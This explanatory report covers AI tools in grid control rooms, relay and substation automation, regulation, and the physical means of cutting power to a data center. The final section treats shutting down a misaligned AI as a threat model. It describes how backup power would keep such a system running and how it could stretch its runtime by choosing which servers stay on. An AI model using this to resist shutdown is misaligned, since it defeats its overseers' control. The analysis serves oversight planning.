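In RAND's simulations, grid performance slipped as more operators adopted AI. The underlying working paper has not been through formal peer review. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025) models a game between companies that generate power and companies that buy it for groups of customers. "AI" in the model is an advantage that the rules give to some players. None of the players runs AI software, and none is a system operator, so the model is more abstract than the simulations of "a working power grid" that RAND describes in its popular article.

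Generators want low costs and buyers want to serve more demand, but all of them pay a penalty when total supply and demand differ. At each step the simulation picks one company at random, which can change how much it produces or consumes unless a communications failure has cut it off. The company usually picks a good option, but not always:

probability of an option ∝ e^(T × payoff)

A higher T makes the company more likely to choose the best option. If T × payoff is 0 for the best option and −3 for the only alternative, the company picks the worse one about 5 percent of the time.

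The researchers separately tested four advantages that AI could give a company: considering every possible option instead of only those close to its current one, acting more often, suffering fewer communications failures, and choosing the best option more reliably. In the main experiment, they gave an advantage to 1, 3, 6, 10 or 12 companies on each side, and also to six companies on one side only. They ran each setting 50 times, for 1,000 steps each time, making about 1,400 runs across the four advantages and seven settings.

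Only the wider choice of options caused the decline. With one or three such companies on each side, the combined payoff rose close to its maximum of about 0 and ended at roughly −15,000 on average. With more companies, the payoff rose faster at first, but more and more runs then fell toward about −4.5 million. In the researchers' version of the original game, no run that settled at that level recovered.

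Large mistakes started the decline. A company free to choose any option occasionally picked a very bad one, and the next company often couldn't compensate. Companies without AI could make only small mistakes, so they kept the system more stable. RAND's article describes the companies without AI as struggling to make sense of the AI users' moves, but the model does not represent understanding or confusion.

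The result is less specific to AI than it sounds. In the original game, every company could choose from the full range of options, with no mention of AI, and Tapia and colleagues saw the same slide when they reproduced it. Their model also can't represent an overloaded line or a blackout. It supports the narrower warning that a system can become unstable when many independent participants can make large, sudden mistakes.

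Tapia and colleagues suggest limiting the range of actions AI can take. When they allowed AI users only small changes, the decline disappeared, but the payoff settled at about −970,000, well below the result with a few unrestricted users. Conventional power plants already have such a limit because they can change their output only so fast. Batteries and large computing loads can change by hundreds of megawatts within seconds, so the warning applies more to software that controls them.

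## AI assistants in control rooms and the rules on who decides

Several organizations are building assistants based on large language models that search procedures, check requests and suggest next steps for control-room staff. Because these assistants output only text, limiting the size of an action offers no protection. They have the second level of authority, because a person decides whether to follow their suggestions. How much protection that gives depends on what the person can check and what the rules require.

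### One outage request in California

The best-documented example is Genie, from the Minnesota software company OATI. In July 2025 OATI announced that CAISO, the system operator for 80 percent of California and part of Nevada, would test Genie on outages. On a transmission grid, an outage usually means that a line, transformer or power plant is out of service, most often for planned maintenance, while customers keep their power. CAISO processes hundreds of outages a day, with peaks in spring and fall.

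Suppose a utility wants to take a transformer out of service from Tuesday to Thursday. It enters the transformer's name and the times on the form, then types a note underneath that the crew will also switch off a neighboring line on Wednesday. If nobody notices the note, CAISO's engineers will study a grid in which that line is still in service. The table follows this invented request through the process Latitude Media describes.

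| Step | What staff do now | What OATI designed Genie to do |
|---|---|---|
| Read the request | Read the form and the note | Pick out key terms and flag the line that appears only in the note |
| Check the history | Search old records | Find past outages with similar equipment, location or procedures |
| Find the rules | Look through operating procedures | Point to the most relevant documents and paragraphs |
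| Study the effect | Enter the data into grid software and run calculations | Supply details; conventional software still does the calculation |
| Decide | Approve, reject or reschedule | Recommend a next step |
| Report | Combine information from several departments | Draft a nightly summary for staff to review |

A separate agent handles each kind of task, which lets CAISO test the agents one at a time. Staff can also type questions to Genie. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* (Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan) gives the example of asking which maintenance requests could limit Path 66, the group of lines between California and Oregon, the next day. Genie first retrieves relevant records and procedures, then writes an answer that cites them. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, reduces invented answers and lets the operator check the answer against the cited records.

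The operator can check what Genie cites more easily than what it leaves out. Abhimanyu Thakur, a vice president at OATI, told Latitude Media that the software could narrow hundreds of documents to the three that matter, and then to the relevant paragraphs. If a fourth document restricts work on that transformer in hot weather, an operator who reads only those three will find that they support the recommendation and will miss the restriction.

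### What became of the pilot

Thakur also said that Genie would make California the first state to "actively manage power outages with AI," which is misleading because most of these outages are scheduled maintenance and Genie was not going to manage them. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, who work at CAISO, wrote that Genie would advise operators, who would make the final decision. Thakur himself described the work more modestly, as improving how staff find and use information.

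In July 2025, CAISO staff were testing four agents individually, and OATI hoped to have the pilot available inside CAISO's outage software by December. CAISO's *California ISO 2025 year in review* still calls the work a pilot project. In 2026, OATI, CAISO and two research institutes compared their experience at an engineering conference in Montreal. OATI's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* presents three deployments as moving beyond the pilot stage, but OATI is the vendor. CAISO does not appear to have published accuracy results or announced that its operators now depend on Genie.

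### Why a fluent wrong answer is dangerous

A conventional power-flow program reports an error when it can't find a solution, but a language model nearly always produces a well-written answer, and its wrong answers read much like its right ones. EPRI, the American research institute, has tested language models on questions about the power industry. On open-ended questions about realistic utility work, accuracy could fall below 50 percent, according to Utility Dive. Newer models may well do better, and an assistant that retrieves the right procedure has an easier task than one answering from memory. But control room operators need to know which answers are wrong, and they can't learn that from an average score.

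This could go wrong for the two towns in the dispatch example. Two lines, each with a limit of 250 MW, together carry 250 MW from town A to town B. Customers in B need 350 MW, and the plant there can produce at most 200 MW. A utility asks to take one line out of service for a day. The assistant answers that the request is safe because the other line can carry the full 250 MW.

That answer is correct except for the word "safe." If the second line fails during the work, B will have only 200 MW to meet 350 MW of demand, and customers who need the other 150 MW will lose power. An experienced operator would ask about the next failure out of habit, but a new operator might not after reading a confidently worded answer with the right numbers in it.

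### eGridGPT and the simulated grid

One remedy is to make a physics simulation check the language model's suggestions. The National Laboratory of the Rockies designed eGridGPT this way when it was still called NREL, and described it as the first research effort to use generative AI in a grid control room. The design has four steps:

1. The language model reads the operating procedures that apply to the situation.
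2. It suggests possible actions.
3. A physics simulation of the grid, or digital twin, calculates what each action would do to flows and voltages.
4. The system recommends an action, and the operator decides.

In the two-town case, the third step could catch the mistake, but only if the simulation covers the right event. Simulating the maintenance alone puts 250 MW on a 250 MW line, which passes. Simulating the maintenance and then the loss of the second line shows the 150 MW shortfall. The check is much stronger if the simulator always runs the operator's full list of possible failures than if the language model chooses which ones to run.

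Some errors would get through even then. If the assistant misreads the form and enters line 1 instead of line 2, the simulator will correctly calculate the effect of switching off the wrong line. A forecast that is too low will make a risky outage look safe. In the worst case, a crew is repairing a line and the assistant suggests closing the line's breaker to relieve an overload elsewhere. The simulation would show lower flows and healthy voltages, because its equations don't include the crew. Grounding cables, locks and switching procedures protect the crew, so the simulation should only be used in addition to them.

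eGridGPT remains a research project. Choi (2026), in *Control Room of the Future*, presented a later addition, an alarm tool called SEA-IT that runs on a model inside the organization's own computers instead of a public cloud. A tool that sorts alarms could help with the floods of alerts that make human override unreliable, although it could also bury the one alarm that mattered. No results from live grid operation seem to be public for either tool.

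### What PNNL and Amazon plan to test

In July 2026, PNNL (2026) announced a partnership with Amazon Web Services to evaluate AI tools for operators dealing with emergencies, security threats and fast changes in supply or demand. The researchers will also develop the tools, and will test scenarios in PNNL's control-room simulator, connected to a secure Amazon cloud system (Tri-Cities Area Journal of Business, *PNNL, Amazon look at AI to solve grid challenges*, 2026). A simulator is the right place to begin because researchers can stage a rare emergency there without risking a real one. The partners have not yet announced any results.

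Slides from Amazon Web Services (2026) describe a possible product, the "Co-Operator", but don't present it as the system PNNL will test. It would use SCADA data, weather, outages and thousands of simulations to give the operator options, with the risks and consequences of each. A "human in the lead" would assess the options and carry out control actions manually. The slides also cite a prediction by the consulting firm Gartner that AI will be in 40 percent of power and utility control rooms by 2027. The prediction is about adoption, so it could include control rooms that use AI to search documents as well as ones that use it to open breakers.

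PNNL has published test results for a different assistant, a language model that turns questions about extreme temperatures into database queries (Chaturvedi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026, *GridCoPilot for Thermal Events*). It got all 64 test queries right, but they came from only two kinds of question, each repeated for 16 regions and two types of event. Even with 64 unrelated questions, a perfect score would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 4.6 percent (at 95 percent confidence). Chaturvedi and colleagues say that more varied wording needs further study, and operators in a hurry will vary their wording. The tool analyzes past and projected conditions and does not advise on live operations.

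| Assistant | What it works on | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Genie | Outage requests at CAISO | Pilot with CAISO staff; no published accuracy |
| eGridGPT | Operating procedures and a simulated grid | Research project; no published results from live operation |
| PNNL and Amazon tools | Emergencies and fast changes on the grid | Tests planned in a simulator |
| GridCoPilot | Questions about extreme temperatures | 64 of 64 set queries correct |

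### Who may decide in North America

NERC's mandatory standards put certified people in charge. System operators and reliability coordinators must staff their real-time desks with people who have passed a NERC examination and kept their certificate current. These organizations must act to keep their part of the grid reliable, directly or by giving operating instructions to others. A company that receives an instruction must carry it out unless doing so is physically impossible, unsafe or illegal, or would damage equipment. When the instruction is spoken, the recipient normally repeats it back and the operator confirms it.

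NERC defines an operating instruction as a command by operating personnel to change or preserve the state of the grid. Text from an AI assistant therefore has no authority until a qualified person adopts it. That person is responsible for a bad instruction even if the software proposed it, and for a failure to act even if the software proposed nothing.

NERC's standards make people and organizations responsible for the result but leave much of the method to them. The standards don't require a person to approve every movement of the equipment, so automatic generation control and relays can act by themselves. They also don't require an operator who follows a recommendation to know how the software produced it. An operator uses the same authority whether they spend an hour on an outage request or click "approve" after five seconds.

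In November 2024, NERC published a white paper on AI in real-time operations. In it, NERC treats AI as support for human operators and warns against trusting it too much. The advice is sensible, but NERC can't fine a utility for ignoring it because a white paper is not a standard.

### The European and joint government rules

The European Union's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if its maker intends it as a safety component in the supply of electricity. According to the Act's introductory text, such components directly protect the infrastructure, or people's health and safety, but are not necessary for the system to function. Software that warns of a dangerous overload could qualify, while software that searches old maintenance records probably would not. The Act also has an exemption for narrow procedural or preparatory work.

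A system like Genie would be hard to classify if a European operator installed one. Drafting the nightly summary looks like preparatory work. But flagging a power line that the utility left off the form protects the grid, and an operator who relied on the flag would be less safe if it failed. The same product could be classified either way, depending on how its maker describes its purpose and how the control room uses it.

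For high-risk systems, the Act requires a design that lets people oversee the software effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret or disregard its output, and stop it. The Act also requires them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The organization using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, which may be too short to investigate a large blackout.

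None of these duties applies to European control rooms yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them for this category until December 2, 2027. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt until their makers change the design significantly, so a tool that a utility installs early in 2027 could remain exempt for years.

Cybersecurity agencies from seven countries, led by those of the United States and Australia, published joint guidance on AI in operational technology in December 2025. The guidance is voluntary, but it addresses language models more directly than NERC's standards or the AI Act do. The agencies advise against letting language models make safety decisions in operational technology and hold people responsible for safety. They also recommend ways to switch to manual or conventional control when the AI fails, and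 they prefer sending data out of the control network to giving AI software permanent access to it. An assistant that receives data over a one-way connection can still give bad advice, but it can't carry out that advice itself.

### Whether anyone can reconstruct what happened

Rules about responsibility need records, because an investigator has to find out what the operator knew and what the software contributed. The expert in Wilden's article said most utilities couldn't reconstruct an AI system's work, but this was a professional opinion and not a survey result, so the word "most" deserves some caution. Still, the article lists output that nobody can audit among the reasons utilities have not deployed AI more widely, so the companies seem to see a problem too.

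New York's regulators wrote in their September order that the extent of AI use in the state's utilities "remains unclear," according to Utility Dive. The utilities have to disclose their AI inventories, policies and procedures, which the regulators will compare with accepted frameworks for AI governance. The regulators' definition of an AI system covers predictions and recommendations as well as decisions, so a utility can't leave out an assistant because a person makes the final decision.

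For the invented transformer request, a useful record would have to contain at least:

- the form and note as they stood when the assistant read them
- the version of the model, and the exact documents it retrieved
- the recommendation the operator saw, and any tool or database the assistant used
- what the operator opened, changed and approved, with times

Investigators would need more than the assistant's final recommendation. If it missed the hot-weather restriction, they would need to know whether it never retrieved the document or retrieved it and ignored the paragraph. They can't settle this by asking the assistant afterward, because language models can give different answers to the same question, the vendor may have updated the model, and an explanation generated later may not match what happened.

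Control rooms already keep logs and record telephone calls, so investigators can often hear an instruction and its confirmation, but these records don't show what the operator read just before picking up the phone. An assistant that reads many systems needs its own account, or its actions will appear in the logs under an employee's name. Netwrix, a security company that sells products for managing accounts, surveyed 1,889 organizations in 60 industries, and about three-quarters said they weren't fully overseeing what their AI accounts did. The survey doesn't show how electric utilities compare with the rest.

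### When approval stops being a decision

An operator can have formal authority over a decision but stop making it in practice. Suppose a team reviews 200 outage requests a day and spends ten minutes on each, about 33 hours of work in total. With an AI assistant, the average falls to one minute, and the total to a little over three hours. One minute is enough time to read a summary and click a button, but not to read the note, the past outages and the procedure behind the summary. If managers then cut staff to fit the shorter reviews, nobody will have time for a ten-minute review even when something looks odd.

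Kroposki's slides on the grid control room list habits of organizations that rarely have accidents, including a reluctance to oversimplify complex situations and respect for people with specialized knowledge. An assistant that reduces hundreds of pages to a few paragraphs is designed to simplify. Its summary is a useful reminder for an operator who knows the full text, but relying on it is riskier for an operator who has read nothing else.

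The approval rate alone is a poor measure of how well staff check recommendations, because they should approve most of what a good assistant recommends. It is more useful alongside an error rate. If 8 of 200 recommendations are wrong and staff approve 198, they have approved at least 6 of the wrong ones. In real work nobody knows which 8 are wrong, but managers can plant known mistakes in practice requests, such as a line that appears only in the note, and count how many the staff catch with and without the assistant. PNNL's simulator would suit such a test.

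Operators may also trust an assistant too little. Sean Burri, an engineer at the utility Dominion Energy, argued in a Utility Dive opinion piece that engineers may ignore a forecast if they can't see the reasons for it. Ignoring an assistant wastes money but leaves the control room no worse off than before. Trusting it too much is more dangerous, because staff stop doing a check they used to do.

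Excessive trust in an assistant could also make it harder for people to cut power to an AI system. If an operator relies on the assistant to find the right procedure or circuit, and it gives the wrong one or none, that could delay an order to disconnect a data center, even if the assistant can't operate breakers. Keeping a printed procedure and a current list of circuits where the assistant can't alter them would remove most of that risk.

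CAISO's first planned measure of success for Genie was whether it reduced the time operators spend reviewing outages. That is reasonable for a tool meant to save work, but review time would also fall if operators stopped reading the requests, so CAISO would need to count the mistakes they catch as well.

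## Automation in substations and emergency protection

An operator has minutes to consider an outage request, but when a tree falls on a power line, substation equipment has to cut the current in about a tenth of a second.

Several lines usually meet at a substation. Each line has its own circuit breaker, and each breaker has at least one relay. The relay gets its measurements from instrument transformers, which reduce thousands of amps to a few that electronics can handle.

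### A fault, step by step

Suppose a branch falls on a high-voltage line that normally carries 500 amps, and the current jumps to 10,000. Heating rises with the square of the current, so the line now heats 400 times as fast. The times below are typical for a 60 Hz transmission line.

| Time after the fault | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Current jumps and voltage drops |
| 10–25 milliseconds | The relay detects the fault and sends a trip signal |
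| 50–80 milliseconds | The breaker's contacts have parted and the arc between them has gone out |
| About half a second to a second | The breaker recloses, in case the branch has fallen clear |
| A fraction of a second later | If the fault is still there, the relay trips the breaker again and it stays open |
| Seconds to minutes | Other switches isolate the damaged section and reroute power to the rest |
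| Hours | A crew makes repairs |

A person takes about a quarter of a second to react to a light, and by then the relay has tripped the breaker and cut off the fault current. The control room would not yet know about the fault, because SCADA readings arrive seconds apart. If a dispatcher opened the breaker after ten seconds instead, the line would absorb more than 100 times as much heat, and nearby generators could fall out of step with the rest of the grid. Relays have always tripped breakers without waiting for a person, so putting AI in a relay would not remove a human decision.

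People control relays through their settings. On local lines, which can tolerate longer delays, a common rule is:

time to trip = M × 0.14 ÷ ((current ÷ pickup)^0.02 − 1)

The pickup is the current at which the relay starts timing, and M is a multiplier the engineer chooses. With M at 0.1, a current of twice the pickup trips the breaker in 1.0 second, and ten times the pickup trips it in 0.3 seconds. On high-voltage lines, many relays instead divide voltage by current to estimate how far away the fault is, and trip the breaker if it is within a set distance.

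### Relays on a network

In an older substation, copper wires carry each measurement to a relay and each trip signal to a breaker. In a digital substation, small computers beside the equipment turn the measurements into data, and relays send their trip signals as messages over a network. The usual standard, IEC 61850, allows about 3 milliseconds for the most urgent messages. A network needs less copper. Devices on it can also raise an alarm as soon as regular messages stop, whereas a broken wire may go undetected until a relay needs it.

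A network also makes it easier to add software, because one computer can receive measurements from the whole substation. *A Scoping Review of Machine Learning Applications in Power System Protection* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2025) calls such a scheme centralized at the substation level. If that computer can also send trip messages, a machine-learning program on it or an intruder on the network could open every breaker that responds to them.

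### How Chattanooga restores power

A relay at the substation can only switch off a whole line. Utilities add automated switches along the line to keep the undamaged parts supplied. EPB, the utility in Chattanooga, Tennessee, used to send a crew to drive along the line looking for the fault. The crew then opened manual switches on either side of the fault, and EPB reclosed the breaker at the substation.

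EPB now has about one automatic switch for every 150 customers on its 12-kilovolt lines. *Analysis of Electric Power Board of Chattanooga Smart Grid Investment* (Starke, Ollis and colleagues, 2017) explains how the switches work together. If switches A and B both measure a fault current that should trip them after one second, and A is closer to the fault, A sends B a message that raises B's delay to two seconds. A opens first, which stops the fault current, and B stays closed, so customers between the two switches keep their power.

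When one of the 46-kilovolt lines that feed the substations fails, the 12-kilovolt switches connect customers to other substations in one or two seconds. A separate controller then finds the damaged section, sends commands through SCADA to isolate it, and restores the rest of the line in one or two minutes. These commands open and close real breakers and switches without human approval. They follow preset curves and logic, and Starke and colleagues do not describe any machine learning in them.

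| Per customer per year | When installation began | When it was finished |
|---|---|---|
| Interruptions | 1.42 | 0.69 |
| Minutes without power | 112 | 61.8 |
| Minutes per interruption (calculated) | 79 | 90 |

The average interruption got longer, probably because automation eliminated many short interruptions and left those that needed a crew. The before-and-after comparison has no similar utility as a control, so weather and other upgrades may account for some of the improvement. One of the report's co-authors also worked at EPB.

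A snowstorm in February 2014 affected about 76,000 customers. EPB says the automation prevented or quickly ended outages for about 40,000 of them. Crews took three days to reconnect the other 36,000.

Other utilities have similar systems. Alabama Power says its own restored service to 440,000 customers in 750 incidents in one year, "without human intervention."

### Where substations use machine learning

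Learning has a much smaller role in switching than these preset rules do.

| Use | Stage | Can it open or close a breaker? |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting faults | Mostly research with simulated data | Only if engineers connect it to the trip circuit |
| Checking for an arc before reclosing | In a commercial relay | It helps decide whether the breaker recloses |
| Choosing relay settings | A utility has used it | No, but the settings decide when the relay trips |
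| Explaining faults to operators | Research | No |
| Advising repair staff | In use at one Chinese company | No |
| Inspecting equipment with robots and drones | In use | Published accounts describe only inspection |

The second and third rows come from *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (2023), a report by the relaying committee (PSRC) of the IEEE, an engineers' association. According to the report, these were the only two existing applications its working group knew of.

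The arc detector deals with a problem that can follow a lightning strike. If only one of a transmission line's three conductors has a fault, the breakers can disconnect that one alone. The two live conductors beside it may still feed a weak arc through the air. If the breakers reclose while the arc is burning, the fault returns and the whole line trips.

A small neural network checks the voltage of the disconnected conductor for signs of the arc. The relay combines the network's output with the results of conventional methods, so the network alone doesn't determine the decision. In one example from PSRC, detecting the end of the arc would have allowed the breaker to reclose after 0.5 seconds instead of 1.2. This is machine learning at the fourth level of authority, where nobody can override it in time, but it performs only a very narrow task.

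After a blackout in Colombia in which a relay failed to trip, the relay's readings did not match the line length in the engineers' study. The utility corrected the length to 6 kilometers and used a program to test many combinations of relay settings against simulated faults. The program supported the engineers' choice of settings and had no part in operating the relay.

Kezunovic (2024) proposes using machine learning to analyze faults for transmission operators, who would then decide what to do. *AI Empowers Substation Maintenance, Boosting Efficiency by 40%* (State Grid Changzhou Power Supply Company, 2026) describes a language model that retrieves manuals, past cases and circuit diagrams for repair staff in China. The company says repairs now take about 40 percent less time. The model can't operate a breaker, but it advises staff who repair protection equipment, so unchecked bad advice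 could leave a relay unable to trip.

### Robots and unattended substations

Many substations around the world have no permanent staff. Operators run them remotely through SCADA, as they did before AI, and technicians visit for inspections and repairs. Robots mostly replace the inspection visits.

Xinhua's *From Sky to Street* (2026) describes drones, robotic dogs and underground sensors that look for faults in China's grid. It reports that in Kunming, robotic dogs monitor substations and drones patrol the lines. VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc chi hàng tỷ USD xây dựng lực lượng robot* reports that State Grid, which serves most of China's provinces, may buy about 8,500 robots in 2026, including around 5,000 robotic dogs. Those figures come from an internal plan that a Chinese news outlet obtained, and State Grid had not commented on them.

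Another Chinese robot tests the porcelain insulators that hold up live 500-kilovolt lines. It checks a string of 35 in six minutes with more than 95 percent accuracy, according to Global Times' *China develops intelligent diagnostic robot for insulators on electricity transmission lines*. If that accuracy is per insulator, the robot could misjudge one or two in every string. A mistake might lead a crew to replace a good insulator or leave a bad one in place, but it would not switch off the line.

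### Shedding load automatically

Relays also protect the grid as a whole. When a large power plant fails, the frequency initially falls at a rate of about

60 × shortfall ÷ (2 × H) hertz per second

The shortfall is measured as a fraction of total demand. H is how many seconds the energy stored in the spinning machines could supply that demand. With a shortfall of 8 percent and an H of 4 seconds, frequency falls by 0.6 Hz per second.

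Suppose under-frequency relays disconnect 5 percent of demand at 59.3 Hz and another 5 percent at 59.0 Hz. This example leaves out generator response and the relays' own short delays. Frequency reaches 59.3 Hz after 1.2 seconds. Disconnecting the first block cuts the shortfall from 8 percent to 3 percent, so frequency falls more slowly and reaches 59.0 Hz 1.3 seconds later. Disconnecting the second block turns the shortfall into a 2 percent surplus, and frequency starts to rise. The relays disconnect both blocks of customers within 2.5 seconds, faster than a dispatcher could telephone a utility.

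This method is crude, since it cut 10 percent of demand to cover a shortage of 8 percent. But each relay needs only its own frequency measurement, so the method still works if the control center or the communications network fails.

Utilities also shed load when voltage stays too low. After a fault, air conditioner motors can stall and draw so much current that voltage doesn't recover, even after the breaker has isolated the fault.

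### Learned emergency control

Researchers want to replace the fixed blocks with software that chooses how much load to disconnect and where. *Data-driven Under Frequency Load Shedding Using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies this idea to frequency, and *Adaptive Load Shedding for Grid Emergency Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applies it to voltage. The software in the second paper takes as input how far voltages are from the levels that recovery rules require. If voltage is recovering well in one town and poorly in another, such software could learn to disconnect load only in the second.

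HADREC is PNNL's reinforcement learning system for emergency control. Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021) include it in a survey of automation for grid operators in *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms*, and say that operators will accept a new tool only if they can take manual control when it malfunctions. An emergency controller could meet that condition before or after an event, but not during one. Su and colleagues note that some emergency controls have to respond within 100 to 300 milliseconds, which is too fast for an operator to take over.

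That deadline is hard for software to meet too, because measurements and commands take time to arrive. An action that worked in a simulator may come too late on a real grid. Size is also an obstacle, as it was for line switching, because some models of the eastern North American grid have more than 60,000 buses. Su and colleagues list real deployments of reinforcement learning in gas turbines, coal-plant boilers and building cooling, but none in emergency grid control.

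### Why protection still uses fixed rules

A technician can test a conventional relay by feeding it a known current and timing how long it takes to trip. With the settings in the earlier example, it should trip in 0.3 seconds at ten times the pickup current. To test a learned detector, engineers have to run it on a large set of sample faults.

In *Protection-Oriented Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Fault Detection in Power Systems* (2026), Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues tested three learned detectors on 9,022 simulated faults on a 90-kilovolt line. One detector, a neural network, based each decision on 6,144 numbers covering 20 milliseconds of voltage and current at eight places. The detectors made a new decision every 2.5 milliseconds. The researchers tuned all three to give a false alarm in at most about one in 1,000 decisions.

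| Detector | Decisions that missed an ongoing fault | Simulations with a false alarm after the fault ended | 95 percent of detections within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 0.007% | 11.3% | 2.4 ms |
| Neural network | 0.008% | 12.7% | 3.0 ms |
| Logistic regression | 1.99% | 16.8% | 14.0 ms |

All three detectors scored above 0.999 on a standard measure of accuracy, where 1 is perfect, but the worst missed faults about 280 times as often as the best. False alarms were rare per decision, but a detector that makes 400 decisions a second has many chances to raise one. If each alarm opened a breaker, more than one fault in ten could lead to an unnecessary trip just after the fault ended. A real relay might require several alarms in a row, which would reduce false trips but delay its response.

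The impressive speeds don't include the time needed to filter measurements, run the software and open the breaker. The test also had no harmless disturbances, such as the current surge when someone switches on a transformer. A relay that can't distinguish such a surge from a fault would cut power to customers unnecessarily.

Simulation is common in this field because real faults are rare. Only 16 percent of the 119 studies that Oelhaf and colleagues reviewed in 2025 used real-world data. According to PSRC, State Grid's 620,000 kilometers of high-voltage lines in China had about 2,000 faults in a year, or about one for every 310 kilometers.

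PSRC also argues that a 99.9 percent success rate, excellent in many uses of machine learning, could mean dozens of wrong operations a day across a major grid. Conventional relays also fail, but engineers can usually find out why. In Colombia, for example, they found a wrong line length and corrected it. If a learned detector failed, they might have to retrain it and then check that it had not become worse at something else.

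The case for machine learning is strongest where conventional protection rules work badly. In the simulations by Oelhaf and colleagues, the peak current during a fault ranged from 283 to 27,395 amps, and a simple current threshold could fail to distinguish the weakest faults from ordinary load. Solar farms and batteries make faults harder to detect because their electronics limit the current they supply to a fault. PSRC recommends adding machine learning to conventional protection instead of replacing it, starting at less critical sites and keeping a backup. The arc detector is consistent with that advice because it is one of several methods in the relay.

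### What people can still do by hand

Substations normally have local controls. A technician can turn a selector switch from "remote" to "local," which blocks commands from the control room but normally leaves the protective relays working. Most high-voltage breakers also have a mechanical release that opens them even if the electronics have failed. A spring or another energy store in the breaker supplies the force, so the technician doesn't need outside power.

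After a breaker opens, an operator or an automatic scheme could close it again or restore power to the same customers over another line. Before working on equipment, crews therefore turn off automatic reclosing, open and lock a second switch that leaves a visible gap in the circuit, and ground the dead conductors. They can also roll some medium-voltage breakers out of their cabinets, so that no software command can close the circuit through them.

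These methods protect crews from mistakes by people and conventional controls, and they would work equally well against an AI system, but they are slow. In EPB's *Striving for operational excellence*, automatic rerouting takes seconds and remote switching by operators takes minutes, while repairs to physical damage have to wait for crews. Even turning a selector switch at an unattended substation requires someone to drive there, find the right breaker and know how to operate it safely. A utility with a handful of crews can't reach dozens of substations at once.

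Locks and visible gaps also protect against software, because software can't physically remove a lock or bridge a gap. VnEconomy reports that State Grid's plan includes humanoid and two-armed robots for maintenance on ultra-high-voltage equipment, but it doesn't mention robots operating breakers. If utilities later let such robots do switching work, a padlock would protect a circuit only if the robots couldn't remove it.

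## How people can cut power to a data center

Locking open a breaker at the substation keeps grid power out of a data center, but the computers inside will probably keep running on the site's batteries and generators, which respond the same way whether a storm or a person cut the supply. People have to cut off every power source to stop the computers.

### From the substation to the rack

Electricity passes through a series of switches on its way to a server, and different people control them. The table describes a typical large site. Switchgear means the cabinets of large breakers that divide the incoming power. An uninterruptible power supply, or UPS, is a battery system that supplies power as soon as the voltage drops.

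| Point | Who can cut the power, and how | Could software block or reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Utility substation | The utility's control room, remotely; a technician, by hand | Software with access to the utility's SCADA could close the breaker again, until someone locks it open |
| Site switchgear | Data center staff, at the breaker or from the site's control system | Automatic controls may connect another supply |
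| Backup generators | Staff, by stopping the engines or opening their breakers | Automatic controls start the engines when the grid fails, unless someone has set them to "off" |
| UPS | Staff, by opening its output breakers | Its controls switch to battery automatically, but power can't pass an open output breaker |
| Computer room | Staff, at the breaker panels or with an emergency button | Usually not, because most small breakers close only by hand |
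| Rack | A technician, by switching off or unplugging it | Software can turn remote-controlled outlets back on, but it can't plug in a cable |

Large sites usually duplicate much of this chain. Two or more lines may come in from the grid, and most servers have two power cords, each with its own breakers and batteries upstream. If someone opens the switches on only one side, the servers draw all their power from the other.

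Most of the automatic controls in the last column use simple logic, not AI. They would keep a misaligned AI running as reliably as they keep a bank's website running.

### What happens when only the grid supply fails

NERC's *Incident Review* describes how data centers move to backup power. The UPS takes over immediately, and its batteries last long enough for a generator to start. Some sites instead use a heavy flywheel, which keeps a generator turning while a diesel engine starts. Generators typically start in about ten seconds, and many sites store fuel for a day or more. If a utility opened every breaker to such a site, the computers would keep running without interruption.

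Staff therefore have to disable the generators as well. If they set the engines to "off" and then open the grid breakers, the batteries will run down and the computers will stop, normally within minutes. Switching off the batteries by hand could take much longer. NERC gives typical sizes of 2 to 5 megawatts for a central UPS and 3 to 4 kilowatts for one inside a rack, so a 100-megawatt site would need at least 20 central units or 25,000 rack units.

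The batteries last longer when the servers draw less power. If they could run all the servers at full load for five minutes, and software shut down nine-tenths of the servers, the rest could run for roughly 50 minutes, as long as the cooling needed little power. A day's worth of diesel would also last much longer. An AI system that needed only a few racks could therefore run for longer than usually estimated, provided it could choose which servers stayed on.

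Some data centers also have their own power plants. In Armstrong County, Texas, developers are building 933 MW of gas turbines with no grid connection at the site of a planned AI data center, according to White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers*. A utility could not cut this power by opening a breaker, but site staff could shut down the turbines or the gas supplier could close a valve.

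### Emergency power-off

The quickest way to stop a whole computer room is an emergency power-off (EPO), usually a covered button near an exit that disconnects the room's computers and their cooling. It exists mainly to protect firefighters from live equipment. Pressing the button normally trips the breakers directly through dedicated wiring, including those between the UPS and the servers, so batteries and generators can't keep the room running. Someone then has to reset the system and restore power, usually by hand.

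Not every data center has an emergency power off (EPO) button. The US electrical code requires a way to disconnect everything in rooms that use its special wiring rules for computer equipment, but owners can follow the ordinary rules instead. Many prefer to, because one accidental press can shut down thousands of servers. Each button covers a room or zone, and a campus may have dozens. If the racks contain their own batteries, the button has to shut those off too.

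The greater limitation is that someone in the building has to press the button, and the people there work for the data center's owner or its contractors. If they refuse, the authorities have to get past the fence and find someone who knows the equipment.

### Cutting supply from outside: Texas in 2021

People outside the site can cut only the grid supply, by having the utility open its breakers. The Texas winter storm of February 2021 showed how fast this can work. Demand peaked at 69,222 MW on Sunday evening, and early on Monday, as plants failed, the frequency fell below 59.4 Hz. According to Utility Dive, generators would have started to disconnect after nine minutes below that level, risking a statewide blackout.

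Community Impact's *ERCOT Texas power system was less than 5 minutes from collapse* (2021) gives the sequence of orders.

| When | Load ERCOT ordered off | What the frequency did |
|---|---|---|
| Before the limit | 2,000 MW | Fell below 59.4 Hz |
| Immediately after | 3,000 MW | Held for seconds, then fell to 59.302 Hz |
| 1:55 a.m. | 3,500 MW | Rose to about 59.7 Hz by 1:57 |
| 2:00 a.m. | 2,000 MW | Rose to 60.1 Hz |

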